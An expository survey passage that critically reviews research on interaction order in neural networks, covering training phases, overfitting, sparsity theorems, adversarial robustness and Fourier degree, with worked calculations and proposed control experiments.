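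All of these networks changed in the same two phases. Before training, the spectrum peaked at the middle orders, a shape the researchers call a spindle. In the first phase, the middle and high orders shrank almost to nothing while the low orders grew. In the second, the networks gained interactions of progressively higher order, and the gap between training and test loss widened.

The second phase coincides with the growth of the loss gap partly by definition, because the researchers in the May 2024 paper set the boundary between the phases at the epoch when the gap began to grow. They observed that the spectrum was concentrated at the lowest orders around that epoch and spread to higher orders afterwards. Test accuracy also keeps rising in the second phase, so the network is still learning something useful.

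Ren and colleagues gave random labels to 1% of the training images in MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 5% in the bird dataset to make overfitting more pronounced. A network can fit those images only by memorizing them, so the second phase may be weaker in ordinary training. They report no error bars.

The salience threshold complicates the claim that training removes interactions in the first phase. Suppose masking all ten patches changes an untrained network's score by 0.1 on average, and the network has many random interactions of size 0.05. The threshold is 0.003, so they all count as salient. If the average change grows to 5 during training, the threshold rises to 0.15 and the same interactions disappear from the plot, even though training has not changed them. Dividing by the mean strength has a similar effect, because the random interactions become a smaller share of the total. A plot of raw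 interaction strengths with a fixed threshold would show how much training removes.

### Why an untrained network peaks in the middle

The researchers regard an untrained network's interactions as noise. In the May 2024 paper, they assume that every interaction is a random number with the same variance. The summed strength at order k is then proportional to C(n,k), the number of ways to choose k of the n variables. With ten variables, it peaks at order 5.

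Ren and colleagues instead start from noise in the scores. If each masked output contains independent noise of variance σ², the dividend of a set of k variables adds and subtracts 2^k such outputs, so its noise has variance 2^k·σ². The dividends of larger sets are therefore noisier, which contradicts the equal variances assumed in May. The summed strength at order k is then proportional to C(n,k)·2^(k/2). For ten variables, this gives the following spectrum.

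| Set order k | Number of sets | Typical size of one dividend, in units of σ | Summed strength, relative to the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1.4 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 45 | 2.0 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 120 | 2.8 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 210 | 4.0 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 252 | 5.7 | 0.85 |
| 6 | 210 | 8.0 | 1 |
| 7 | 120 | 11.3 | 0.81 |
| 8 | 45 | 16.0 | 0.43 |
| 9 | 10 | 22.6 | 0.13 |
| 10 | 1 | 32.0 | 0.02 |

The table is a calculation for plain dividends, not a published finding. The search for the shortest list of AND and OR terms and the salience threshold could each move the peak. An untrained network is also more orderly than a table of random numbers. But the calculation shows that a spindle can appear without learning or a preference for middle-sized combinations. The shape also depends on adding up the dividends at each order. With the average size of a dividend plotted instead, the same random function would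 peak at order 10.

### Why this does not contradict the weak middle

The same random function has the U-shaped spectrum calculated earlier when its interactions are plotted by context order. With ten variables, a pair's interaction at context order 4 is typically 0.12 times as large as at orders 0 and 8. The same function can look weak in the middle of this plot and strong in the middle of the dividend plot because there are more contexts and more sets of middle size than of any other size. Averaging over many contexts cancels noise, while summing the absolute values of many dividends accumulates it.

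The experiments also use different inputs. In the image experiments on set order, the researchers mask only the ten chosen patches of an 8-by-8 grid, so the other 54 are always visible. Zhang, Ren and Lou (2026) state this explicitly for their own version of the method in *Mathematical Principles and Experimental Discoveries of the Emergence of Symbolic Patterns*. Any two of the ten patches therefore have between 54 and 62 of the other 62 patches as context. These experiments cover only the upper end of the context-order scale and never test the network on a half-visible image.

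The permanently visible patches also change what set order means. If R is any group of the 54 patches, the measured dividend of a set S among the ten is

U′(S) = Σ_R U(S∪R),

where U is the dividend in the full grid. For example, if a network uses an AND of twenty patches and three of them are among the ten, the measurement records an interaction of order 3. A low-order spectrum therefore does not show that the network combines only a few patches of the image.

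This helps explain how the spectrum by set order can change so much during training while the U-shaped curves of Deng and colleagues hardly change after epoch 10. The two kinds of curve summarize different quantities over different ranges of visibility.

### The theory of parameter noise

Ren and colleagues explain the second phase with a model of learning under noise. They write the score on a masked input as a sum of interactions, each of which switches on when all of its variables are visible. They then treat training as a regression in which the network tries to match the interactions it will have at the end. Noise in the network's parameters disturbs the switches, and the variance of this noise doubles with each additional variable in the set. The best interaction strengths under such noise are

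ŵ = (JᵀJ + 2ⁿD)⁻¹ JᵀJ w*.

Here w* contains the final interactions, J records which ones each masked input switches on, and D is a diagonal matrix whose entry for each set of k variables is the noise variance 2^k·σ². The formula is a form of ridge regression, a standard method that shrinks estimates toward zero, and here the penalty is larger for larger sets. When σ² is zero, ŵ equals w*.

For a single interaction among k variables, which is switched on in one of every 2^k masked inputs, the formula reduces to ŵ = w*/(1 + 4^k·σ²). At σ² = 0.01, a pair has 86% of its final strength, a set of four has 28% and a set of six has 2%. If the noise falls to σ² = 0.0001, the set of six reaches 71%. Larger interactions therefore appear later as the noise declines.

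Only one of the two factors of 2^k in this example comes from the noise. The other arises because random masking rarely leaves every member of a large set visible, so the interaction among its members has less effect on the overall fit. The network, however, trains on intact inputs, in which every set is fully visible. Part of the preference for small sets therefore comes from fitting a regression over all masked inputs, which is a different problem from the one the network solves.

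In their noise model, Ren and colleagues assume that the errors of different interactions are independent. But these errors should be correlated, because overlapping sets share masked outputs and random changes in a network's parameters would affect many masked outputs at once. They prove the formula for ŵ but not its most important consequence, that small interactions lose their relative advantage as σ² falls, which they support with calculations for several values of n.

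The predicted spectra match the measured ones well throughout the second phase. However, Ren and colleagues took w* from the fully trained network and chose the σ² that gave the best match at each epoch. The match therefore shows that a single declining quantity can describe the path from low orders to the final spectrum, but the theory does not predict the final spectrum itself or when the larger interactions will appear. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know exactly how σ² relates to the course of training. They explain the first phase only in words, as the removal of random initial interactions.

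### Comparing interactions in training and test data

The link between large interactions and overfitting depends on whether these interactions recur in new data. Huilin Zhou and colleagues introduced a test of this at the 2024 AAAI conference and found that larger interactions recur less. The May 2024 paper on the two phases applies the same test to four image networks.

For each category, the researchers average every interaction over the training images and, separately, over the test images. They treat positive and negative effects as separate entries. They then compare the two lists using Jaccard similarity, which takes the smaller and larger value for each entry and divides the sum of the smaller values by the sum of the larger ones. For example, if two interactions average 0.4 and 0.2 in the training data and 0.2 and 0.2 in the test data, the similarity is 0.4/0.6, or about 0.67. Identical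 lists score 1, and lists with nothing in common score 0.

The similarity fell as order increased in all four networks: LeNet on MNIST, VGG-11 on CIFAR-10, and VGG-13 on both the bird photographs and Tiny-ImageNet. *Randomness of Low-Layer Parameters Determines Confusing Samples in Terms of Interaction Representations* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) reports the same decline in four more cases, including ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 and a small BERT model on sentences.

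The decline is consistent with overfitting, but noise in the estimates could produce it even if every interaction carried over perfectly to the test data. Suppose each interaction has the same true average in the training and test data, and these averages vary by the same amount at every order. Suppose also that the estimates contain independent noise, whose variance is 2% of the variance of the true averages for single variables and doubles with each additional variable. If the true averages and the noise are normally distributed, the expected similarity is about 0.82 at order 1, 0.39 at order 6 and 0.19 at order 10, compared with about 0.17 for pure noise.

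Larger combinations are also rarer. If each of five features appears in 80% of a category's images, independently of the others, all five appear together in only 33%. The average for the combination therefore depends on fewer images. The combination may still be a reliable sign of the category, even though most test images lack it. The comparison also matches patches by their position, so a real combination may fail to match because the object is in a different place in each image.

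Comparing two halves of the training data could separate these explanations. Overfitting to the training images affects both halves equally, while noise and rarity reduce the similarity between them. If similarity fell with order as fast between the halves as it does between training and test data, the published decline would be weak evidence of overfitting.

### Wrong labels and second networks

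The May 2024 paper also examines images with wrong labels, which a network has to memorize. The researchers picked images that a trained network classified with low confidence and changed each label to the network's second choice. Networks trained on the altered data used much higher-order interactions for these images than for ordinary ones. (The main text says that they relabelled 0.17% of the training images, while the appendix describes 100 images per category, which would be about ten times as many.)

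This connects large interactions with memorization more directly, but the relabelled images were already unusual. A network may need large interactions to recognize a badly drawn digit even when its label is correct. Comparing the relabelled images with equally low-confidence images that kept their labels would isolate the effect of the wrong label.

Another method uses a second network to judge each interaction separately. He, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, train a baseline network on the test data. They count an interaction as generalizable if it is salient in both networks and has the same sign in both, assuming that the baseline has learned the patterns in the test data.

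In 2026, Zhang and colleagues used this method on VGG-16. They trained the main network on one half of the Tiny-ImageNet training set and the baseline on the other. More than 70% of the interaction strength at order 1 was generalizable, compared with 32.75% at order 6. Positive interactions transferred more than negative ones (42.7% versus 31.6%). After only eight epochs, most of the strength was at orders 1 and 2, where transfer was already high.

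These figures are more informative than a similarity score because they show how much of the strength at each order recurs. About a third of the sixth-order strength carried over, so it is unlikely that all large interactions are overfitting. An interaction may fail to recur because it is specific to the training images, because the second network solved the task differently, or because the extraction split the same scores into different AND and OR terms. The third cause could be substantial, since Chen and colleagues found that the extraction can give quite different lists of interactions even for the same network and sentence.

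Training two networks on the same half of the data would show how much they disagree for reasons other than differences in their data. The 2026 paper contains a related comparison of large language models, such as Qwen2.5-7B and a version of Llama that DeepSeek trained to reason. When two models predicted the same next word from the same prompt, the proportion of interactions they shared was highest at orders 1 and 2. Zhang and colleagues draw no strong conclusions about orders 8 to 10, where there were very few interactions. This comparison did not involve one model trained on the training data and another on the test data, so agreement between networks may decline with order for reasons that have little to do with overfitting.

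### Decaying and spindle-shaped spectra

*Revisiting Generalization Power of a DNN in Terms of Symbolic Interactions* (Cheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the strength of generalizable interactions decreases with order, while non-generalizable interactions are strongest at middle orders.

This is consistent with transfer declining steadily as order increases. There are many more sets of five variables than of nine, so order 5 can account for most of the strength that doesn't transfer, even if a smaller share of the strength transfers at order 9.

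Cheng and colleagues' main evidence comes from following VGG, AlexNet and BERT networks through training. Just before the loss gap opened, the spectra decayed as order increased. They then trained the networks further and subtracted each earlier spectrum from the later one. The difference was spindle-shaped, but they took its absolute value, so an order that became weaker would also count as having gained new interactions.

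Adding random noise to the parameters of trained networks changed their interactions. These changes had a spindle-shaped spectrum, which grew with the amount of noise. Small adversarial changes to the input images had the same effect.

These experiments show how noise changes the spectrum, but they do not test whether the new interactions fail to transfer. The researchers assume that the added noise is non-generalizable. The calculation for a random function already predicts a spindle when changes in the masked outputs are erratic, even if those changes are unrelated to overfitting. To show that overfitted interactions form a spindle, the researchers would need to identify those interactions separately, for example by their absence from a baseline network.

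Cheng and colleagues also show how to split a measured spectrum into the two parts. They model the spindle with a smooth version of the binomial coefficient, β·C(αn,m), where m is the set order, α controls how many variables take part and β controls the height. For the decaying part, they use Ren and colleagues' noise formula, with one parameter for the noise level and another for the overall strength. They fit all four parameters to the measured curve, leaving only small errors. When they added noise to a network, the spindle grew while the decaying part stayed nearly the same.

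A good fit shows that the sum of two flexible curves resembles the measured spectrum, but not that one curve contains the interactions that generalize. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot classify individual interactions this way, since an interaction in the decaying part may fail to generalize and one in the spindle may generalize.

### Three phases and the question of cause

He et al. divide training into three phases instead of two. In the first, as in the two-phase account, the network loses random interactions and gains simple ones that transfer well. Larger interactions grow in the other two phases, which differ in how the test loss changes. In the second phase, the new interactions transfer less well, but the test loss still falls, more and more slowly. In the third, very few of the new interactions transfer, the loss gap keeps widening and the test loss may rise.

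This account fits the continued rise in test accuracy better, because it allows some of the larger interactions to be useful. The boundary between the last two phases is less clear, because in both phases the interactions increase in order and transfer less and less to test data.

He and colleagues call the learning of non-generalizable interactions "the direct cause" of the loss gap. Their evidence is that the number of interactions and their average transfer change along with the gap during training. But many other things change at the same time, including the network's confidence and how closely it fits individual training images. Growing confidence could widen the gap on its own, as in the networks steered toward different context orders. Zhang and colleagues are more careful in their 2026 paper, where they describe "a strong association" between larger interactions and overfitting.

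The decomposition allows a stronger test. The score v is the log-odds of the correct category, so the loss on an input is log(1 + e^(−v)). Researchers could drop all interactions above a chosen order, add up the rest, and recompute the loss on training and test images. If the gap between training and test loss nearly disappeared, the larger interactions would at least account for it numerically. If it remained, the cause would have to be in the smaller interactions or in the score from the patches that are always visible. Showing that the larger interactions cause the gap would still require changing them during training without also changing the training images.

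*Mesoscopic learning dynamics of extensive-width neural networks* (2026) describes a similar sequence using a different theoretical approach, without masking. It studies a student network that learns to imitate a teacher network. In simulations with 50 inputs, a width of 200 and three different activation functions, the first- and second-order parts of the match between the networks began to change before the higher-order parts. Order here refers to terms in a mathematical description of that match, so the result does not replicate the two phases, but it does support the broader idea that networks learn simpler structure first. In this setting, the higher-order parts can belong to the function the student is supposed to learn, so learning them late need not mean overfitting.

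The masking-based papers on the two phases and on transfer all have Quanshi Zhang as a co-author and use very similar settings. Their agreement across many architectures shows that the method gives consistent results, but it is weaker evidence that the results would hold with a different choice of variables, masking or extraction. An independent group would be more likely to vary these choices.

### Samples that depend on the early layers

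Zhang and colleagues found in 2025 that when a network begins to overfit, large interactions with opposing signs appear on only some inputs, which they call confusing samples. Most other inputs continue to have mainly low-order interactions. When the spectrum is averaged over inputs, a rise at high orders may therefore come from a minority of them.

To compare two networks, the researchers calculated the average order of each input's interactions, weighted by their strength. They plotted one network's averages against the other's, so inputs with similar averages in both would lie near the diagonal. For networks trained on CIFAR-10 from different starting parameters, most points were far from the diagonal. The two networks had similar accuracy but different confusing samples.

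The early layers had the largest effect on which samples were confusing. The researchers copied the first nine convolutional layers from a trained network into two ResNet-56 networks, then trained the two on separate sets of 1,000 images. The two networks had similar confusing samples among the test images, and sharing only the first layer was enough to produce this similarity. Networks that shared early layers also had largely the same confusing samples when their later layers, or even their overall architectures, differed. Sharing the first transformer block of a small BERT model gave similar results.

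These results complicate the link between large interactions and memorization. Apart from any influence through the copied layers, the two ResNets had no training images in common, yet both used large interactions on the same test images. Memorization of particular training images is therefore unlikely to explain the agreement. The large interactions seem to depend at least partly on how the early layers represent an image.

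The measurement may also favour this result because the researchers use patches of an intermediate feature map as variables. Masking a patch removes the same features from two networks if they share the layers that produce this map, but different features if they don't. Networks with different early layers could therefore show different interactions even if they treated the intact image alike. Masking pixels in the original image would give every pair of networks the same variables. Most of the evidence is also in scatter plots, and reporting a correlation for each pair would make the comparisons easier to judge.

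Confusing samples overlap considerably with the samples that have the highest loss, but loss alone is a poor way to tell which inputs have large interactions. Some high-loss inputs have few large interactions, and a network can classify some confusing samples with high confidence. In those confusing samples, many low-order interactions support the correct category and outweigh the larger interactions, which mostly cancel each other out.

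### The conditions of the sparsity theorem

These papers treat a short list of interactions as a faithful account of the network, and they cite a theorem to justify it. The theorem limits the number of AND interactions larger than a threshold τ to the order of n^ξ/τ, which is far below 2^n when n is large. It requires three conditions:

- The network has no interactions above some order M.
- Its average score rises as more variables become visible.
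- The average score does not fall too quickly under masking. With k′ visible variables, the average change from the fully masked score must be at least (k′/k)^p times the change with k variables, for every k′ ≤ k and some positive constant p.

The theorem's first condition assumes that very large interactions are absent, so the theorem cannot serve as evidence that networks avoid them. Ren and colleagues justify the condition by arguing that such interactions usually represent overfitted patterns that a network is unlikely to need. The condition is therefore most doubtful for overfitted networks, which the same researchers say have large interactions.

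The papers also give different ranges for the exponent: 0.9 to 1.2 in the May 2024 paper, 1.9 to 2.2 in Ren and colleagues' paper, and 1.5 to 2 in Cheng and colleagues' paper. For ten variables, the size the experiments use, n^0.9 is about 8 and n^2.2 is about 158.

Direct measurements support short lists of salient interactions better than the theorem does. In the 2026 paper, Zhang and colleagues measured image networks, a point-cloud network and language models with up to 14 billion parameters. With nine or ten variables per input, the average number of salient interactions ranged from 10.2 to 79.1 across models. The 100 strongest interactions reproduced the scores on all masked inputs with an R² of about 0.997, where 1 is a perfect match.

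The 2026 paper also replaces the three conditions with two. The average score must rise as more variables become visible, and its rate of increase must change smoothly. Neither condition directly rules out large interactions, because both concern only the average score at each level of visibility, and interactions of the same order that cancel each other do not affect that average. For example, ten variables form 252 sets of five. If half had a dividend of 1 and the other half had −1, the average score would be the same at every level of visibility as if all 252 dividends were zero.

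Zhang and colleagues account for this with a factor η, which is 1 when the interactions at each order do not cancel and 0 when they cancel completely. Their limit on the number of salient interactions is inversely proportional to η, so the limit becomes infinite under complete cancellation. They measured η rather than deriving it from the two conditions. It averaged 0.376 for language models, where it was above 0.1 for 96.6% of inputs, and 0.247 for convolutional networks, where it was above 0.1 for 86.9%. The limit is weakest for inputs with many large interactions of opposite sign, which these researchers associate with overfitting.

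## Interaction order and adversarial attacks

Zhang's group also connects high-order interactions with adversarial attacks. The attacker looks for a perturbation δ that maximizes the classification loss when added to an input x. Usually, no single input value may change by more than a limit ε.

A common method is projected gradient descent (PGD). At each step, it calculates how the loss depends on each input value and moves that value by a fixed amount in the direction that raises the loss. It then pulls back any value that has moved more than ε from the original. An untargeted attack can produce any wrong category, while a targeted one aims for a particular category.

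### The change at each order

*A Unified Game-Theoretic Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness* reports that attacks mainly change interactions at high context orders. The group attacked six convolutional networks trained on ImageNet and one point-cloud network. They set ε to 32/255, an eighth of the range of pixel values, and matched the attacks so that each shifted the network's raw category scores by about 8. They measured I^(m) on the original and attacked images, using the same grid and numbers of pairs and contexts as in the 2021 survey. The score was log p, where p is the probability of the correct category.

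In an ordinary ResNet-18, the adversarial attack slightly decreased interactions of order below 0.5n and lowered the average interaction at order 0.95n from 0.01 to −0.059. High-order interactions rose for the wrong category that the attack produced. Unlike J^(m), these average interactions keep their signs, so positive and negative interactions of different pairs can cancel. Replacing masked patches with zeros instead of average values did not change the conclusion.

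The researchers also measured networks that had undergone adversarial training, which is training on attacked images. The table gives each order's share of the total change in ResNet-18 across the eleven orders they measured. The weighted columns are a new calculation that multiplies each share by the order's weight in the score, w^(m), and scales the results so that the largest is 1.

| Context order | Ordinary: share of change | Ordinary: weighted | Adversarially trained: share of change | Adversarially trained: weighted |
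|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1n | 0.3% | 0.13 | 1.6% | 0.29 |
| 0.3n | 0.8% | 0.26 | 5.5% | 0.78 |
| 0.4n | 1.4% | 0.40 | 8.2% | 1 |
| 0.5n | 2.1% | 0.50 | 9.5% | 0.96 |
| 0.7n | 6.6% | 0.93 | 10.0% | 0.61 |
| 0.9n | 21.9% | 1 | 14.4% | 0.28 |
| 0.95n | 38.3% | 0.84 | 16.0% | 0.15 |

The highest orders have little weight in the score, so the unweighted shares exaggerate their importance. After weighting, the ordinary network's curve is nearly level from 0.7n to 0.95n, and the adversarially trained network's curve peaks near the middle. If all the changes have the same sign, orders above 0.5n account for about three quarters of the fall in the ordinary network's score and about half of the fall in the adversarially trained network's score. The claim about high orders therefore holds for the ordinary network.

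The weighting assumes that the sampled pairs are typical of all pairs, which is doubtful. In a separate experiment with 32 attack steps, I^(m) fell by 0.15 at 0.7n and by 0.61 at 0.95n. If these were averages over all pairs, the orders between 0.7n and 0.95n alone would lower log p by more than 400, putting p below 10^−170. The sample may have favoured neighbouring patches, as the one in the bottleneck experiments did.

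### Masking also removes the attack

PGD computes the perturbation for the complete image. Measuring an interaction requires masking patches, which also removes the perturbation on those patches. At order 0.1n, at most 28 of the 256 patches are visible, so about 11% of the perturbation remains. At 0.95n, about 96% remains. When every patch is masked, the original and attacked images are identical. We therefore expect an attack to have less effect in small contexts, regardless of what the network has learned.

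The group's theoretical argument resembles this objection. The researchers prove that if v(S) measures the remaining uncertainty about the category, I^(m) equals a conditional mutual information, the information that two patches share about the category given the context. They infer that high-order interactions are affected more because they are "conditioned on more contextual perturbations". But larger contexts contain more of the perturbation in any network, so this is not evidence of a weakness specific to high-order interactions.

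Dilution alone does not fully explain the result, however. Let A(k) be the average amount by which the attack lowers the score when k patches are visible. Averaged over all pairs, the attack changes I^(m) by

A(m+2) − 2A(m+1) + A(m).

If the attack's effect A(k) grows in proportion to the number of visible patches k, this expression is zero at every order. If A(k) grows as k², the change is the same at every order, and if it grows as k³, the change is proportional to m+1. The change is therefore concentrated at high orders only if the attack's effect grows at an accelerating rate as more of the image appears.

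Some acceleration is likely because PGD adjusts all the patches together, so the attack should weaken quickly when some are missing. From 0.1n to 0.9n, however, the share of the change rises 73-fold in the ordinary ResNet-18 and only ninefold in the adversarially trained one. This comparison is better evidence than either curve alone because the researchers masked both networks' inputs in the same way. But each network has its own perturbations, so the comparison still involves two different attacks.

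Stronger attacks hardly altered the pattern. As the number of PGD steps rose from 4 to 32, the changes at 0.7n and 0.95n both grew almost threefold, and the change at 0.95n went from 4.4 to 4.0 times the change at 0.7n. We would expect this if the number of visible patches largely determined the pattern, but a weakness at high orders could also produce it.

A more direct test would be to optimize the perturbation on images with a random half of their patches masked, then measure every order again. If the largest changes moved toward the middle orders, the original result would mainly reflect the kind of image the attacker optimized for.

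The researchers also tried to undo attacks by replacing random pixels with the average of the surrounding ones. For ResNet-18, replacing 10%, 20% and 30% of the pixels corrected 20%, 36% and 44% of the misclassified images. Masking a single square that covered a quarter of the image corrected only 7%. The researchers attribute the benefit to removing high-order interactions.

A simpler explanation is that filling scattered pixels from their neighbours removes some of the perturbation but keeps most of the picture, whereas the square also removes a quarter of the picture. Each attack stopped as soon as it succeeded, so many of the images were probably close to the boundary between two categories. A small disturbance could have moved them back across it.

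### Consistency across contexts

To explain why adversarial training helps, the researchers measured how consistently a pair of patches affects the score. For each pair and order, they divided the absolute value of the average joint effect by the average absolute value of the joint effects:

|mean of Δv(i,j,S)| / mean of |Δv(i,j,S)|.

The ratio is 1 if the pair's effect has the same sign in every context and close to 0 if positive and negative effects cancel. For example, joint effects of 2, 2, −1 and −1 give a ratio of 0.5/1.5, or about 0.33. Adversarially trained networks had higher ratios than ordinary ones, especially at low orders.

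The researchers conclude that adversarial training makes low-order interactions more specific to one category. They argue that attackers build the high-order interactions of a wrong category out of low-order ones. This is difficult when, for example, the patches on a peacock's body clearly indicate a peacock and so can't be used to support "bicycle".

However, the ratio measures how steady the joint effect of patches is as their surroundings change, not how specific that effect is to a category. It uses the score of only one category, so a pair of water patches that always raised the scores of ten kinds of waterbird could have a ratio of 1 for each of them. Joint effects are steadier in adversarially trained networks, which could make those networks harder to attack even if the group is wrong about how attackers combine small interactions into large ones.

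The researchers report only this ratio and not its denominator, which could show whether the middle-order effects behind the bottleneck are weak or merely inconsistent.

### Attacks on steered tabular networks

In 2021, Deng and colleagues tested the link between order and robustness by attacking networks they had trained to favor interactions of different orders. They used MLP-5 and MLP-8 on the census and television tables. For the low-order networks, one loss encouraged orders up to 0.5n and another penalized orders above 0.6n. The high-order networks had the reverse. The middle-order networks used L+(0.3, 0.7), as before.

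The attack was untargeted PGD with a step size of 0.01. It ran for 100 steps with ε = 0.6 on the census data and for 50 steps with ε = 0.2 on the television data. Accuracy under attack, in percent, was as follows.

| Data and network | Low-order | Normal | Middle-order | High-order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census, MLP-5 | 42.40 | 38.22 | 15.93 | 7.31 |
| Census, MLP-8 | 44.65 | 39.33 | 18.10 | 2.02 |
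| Television, MLP-5 | 29.76 | 27.01 | 23.70 | 22.00 |
| Television, MLP-8 | 28.86 | 25.92 | 22.55 | 20.58 |

The ranking is the same in all four rows, and dilution by masking cannot explain it because accuracy was measured on complete inputs. But the size of the effect varies greatly. For MLP-8, the low-order version beats the high-order one by 43 percentage points on the census data and by 8 on the television data. The census attack used three times the ε, which may explain part of this difference, although the meaning of ε also depends on how the columns were scaled.

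None of these networks is robust in a practical sense. Both tasks have two categories, so a model that always gave the more common answer would be right at least half the time, even under attack. The networks are also very small. Several census columns, such as occupation, are categories, so shifting their numerical codes slightly may produce a row that couldn't describe a real person.

The results for middle-order networks are a problem for the claim that vulnerability comes mainly from high-order interactions. These networks do worse than normal networks in every row, and on the census data their accuracy is less than half that of normal networks. Normal networks trained on these tabular datasets have strong high-order interactions, and the middle-order loss shifts interaction strength toward the middle orders. If high orders were the main weakness, this shift should have improved robustness,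 unless losing low-order interactions did more harm. Deng and colleagues (2025) place both normal and middle-order networks between the two extremes, which hides the difference between them.

The training losses could also make the networks more sensitive in ways that the spectrum does not capture. If a complete census row has a score of 6 and all twelve columns contribute equally, each adds 0.5. A high-order network has to keep its score near zero while half the columns are masked, so the last six to be unmasked would add 1 each. If the score changes just as steeply for small shifts in the values, the same perturbation would change it about twice as much. The middle-order loss similarly rewards a steep rise in the score as more columns become visible.

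Deng and colleagues also weighted the losses differently, using a weight of 10 in the low-order and middle-order networks but 1 in the high-order networks. The differences in robustness therefore reflect both order and the extra training. To separate these effects, researchers could measure how steeply each network's score changes around real inputs, then compare networks of different orders whose scores change equally steeply.

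PGD can also fail against a network whose gradients give poor directions, which makes the network look more robust than it is. Researchers could check the low-order networks without gradients by trying many random perturbations, since the data has so few columns.

### Attacks that transfer between networks

An attack transfers if a perturbation computed on one network, the source, also fools another, the target. Wang, Ren and colleagues (2020), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting and Boosting Adversarial Transferability*, studied transfer by treating pieces of the perturbation as the variables. They defined v(S) as the highest score of any wrong category minus the score of the correct one when the attacker adds only the pieces in S. The image itself is never masked, so these experiments avoid the problems that masking it causes.

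For n pieces, the average interaction over all pairs has a simple form:

1/(n−1) × the mean over i of {[v(N) − v(N∖{i})] − [v({i}) − v(∅)]}.

This compares what a piece adds when all the others are present with what it adds alone. The average is high when the pieces depend on one another to work.

Wang and colleagues generated perturbations on two ResNets and two DenseNets, then tested the ResNet perturbations on the DenseNets and vice versa. They varied the attack settings while keeping the overall perturbation size fixed. Perturbations with weaker interactions transferred better. They also proved that an attack with many small steps produces interactions at least as large, on average, as those from a single step of roughly the same total size. This fits an earlier finding that attacks with many steps overfit the source network.

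Averaging gradients over noisy copies of the image improves transfer, and Wang and colleagues prove that it tends to reduce interactions. They prove the same for momentum, which carries over part of the previous step's direction, but only for a modified version of the method that keeps perturbation sizes comparable.

The strongest evidence is that adding a penalty on interactions to the attack made perturbations transfer better to other models. This goes beyond a correlation, but the penalty may help for another reason. Calculating it means testing the attack with parts of the perturbation missing, which favours perturbations that work under varied conditions. Such perturbations could transfer well even if interaction strength had no effect of its own.

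Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022) extend the argument to twelve methods in *Proving Common Mechanisms Shared by Twelve Methods of Boosting Adversarial Transferability*. They report that high-order interactions account for most of an attack's effect but transfer less well than low-order ones. Their explanation is that the second most likely category often differs between networks, so a perturbation whose pieces work closely together to promote that category in the source network may fail on a target network.

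Order here instead counts the other pieces of the perturbation that are present, so a high order means that nearly the whole attack has been applied to a complete image. The result describes how the parts of an attack combine. It does not show that networks which use high-order interactions to classify ordinary images are easier to attack.

### Whether large interactions are inherently fragile

There is good mathematical reason to suspect that interactions among many variables are fragile. Suppose each of ten inputs is normally 1 and becomes 0 when masked, and the score is their product. Lowering every input by 0.1 reduces the score from 1 to 0.9^10, or about 0.35. If the score were their average, it would fall only to 0.9.

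Research on Bayesian neural networks, which hold a probability distribution over each weight instead of a single value, supports a similar idea for random noise. At ICML 2023, Qihan Ren, Huiqi Deng and colleagues argued that these networks are less likely than ordinary ones to encode complex interactions, as measured by set order. Random variation in the weights acts much like noise in the inputs and, as in the theory of parameter noise, makes the interactions of larger sets harder to learn. However, a network can tolerate random noise and still be easy to attack, because an attacker chooses the most damaging perturbation.

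Interactions measured by masking also don't fully capture robustness, because masking compares only the real value of each input with a baseline, while an attack depends on how the function behaves near the real value. For example, consider the product of ten inputs and a rule that outputs 1 if every input is above 0.5 and 0 otherwise. If the real inputs are all 1 and the baseline is 0, the two functions agree on every masked input, so they have identical interactions at every order. But lowering each input by 0.1 reduces the product and leaves the rule's output at 1.

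A function with no interactions can also be vulnerable. Suppose a score adds up 10,000 pixels, each with a weight of 0.01 or −0.01. An attacker who changes every pixel by 0.03 in the harmful direction lowers the score by 3. If the score is the log-odds of the correct category and starts at 2, the probability falls from 88% to 27%. In 2014, Ian Goodfellow and colleagues similarly attributed adversarial examples to the largely linear behaviour of networks.

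In the appendix to their 2021 paper, Deng and colleagues concede that "the order of interactions does not fully determine the adversarial robustness". They give the example of adversarial training, which makes interactions more robust to attack. The 2025 version of the paper repeats the tabular results without this concession and concludes that vulnerability "primarily stems from high-order interactions". It adds no attacks on larger steered networks.

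A rival account attributes vulnerability to the features a network uses, whatever their order. In 2019, Andrew Ilyas and colleagues argued that networks rely on features that predict the category but that small changes to an image can reverse. They altered images so that a network assigned them to a different category, relabelled them with that category and trained a new network on the result. The labels looked wrong to people, yet the new network classified ordinary images much better than chance. The alterations must therefore have contained patterns useful for recognizing real images.

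A fragile feature of this kind could be a faint texture within one patch or a pattern spread over the whole image, so both accounts can be partly right. A researcher could compare them by training two networks with similar order spectra, one on ordinary images and the other on attacked ones. If order matters most, the two networks should be about equally robust. If the network trained on attacked images is much harder to attack, the difference must come from something the order spectrum does not measure.

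## Learning parities and the order of interactions in language models

Estimates of a trained network's order spectrum depend on how researchers mask the inputs. Theorists avoid this problem by training networks on artificial functions whose order they know in advance. They usually measure order by Fourier degree, a third notion of order besides context order and set order. Fourier methods have also let researchers search for interactions in texts of hundreds of words, whereas the experiments on set order used texts of about ten words.

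### Fourier degree

Suppose a function has n inputs that are each on or off. Write x_i = 1 when input i is on and x_i = −1 when it is off. Every such function is a weighted sum of products of inputs, with only one possible choice of weights:

f(x) = Σ_T F(T) × ∏_(i∈T) x_i,

where T runs over all sets of inputs and the product for the empty set is 1. This is the function's Fourier expansion, or Walsh-Hadamard transform. The degree of a term is the number of inputs in T, and the degree of the function is that of its largest term with a nonzero coefficient. *Higher-Order Token Interactions via Quantum Attention* (2026) uses this degree as its definition of interaction order.

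With two inputs, the AND is (1 + x1 + x2 + x1x2)/4, which equals 1 when both are on and 0 otherwise. The exclusive or (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one input is on, is (1 − x1x2)/2. The table lists the values for the empty set, input 1, input 2 and the pair.

| Function | Harsanyi dividends | Fourier coefficients |
|---|---|---|
| AND | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4 |
| XOR | 0, 1, 1, −2 | 1/2, 0, 0, −1/2 |

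The AND has one nonzero dividend and Fourier terms of every degree. The XOR has three nonzero dividends and one Fourier term besides the constant.

Fourier coefficients are also related to context order. For a pair, 4F({i,j}) is the unweighted average of the joint effect Δv(i,j,S) over all contexts S. Most contexts contain about half of the other variables. With 256 variables, about 95% of contexts have between 111 and 143 members, so a pair's Fourier coefficient reflects almost only the middle context orders.

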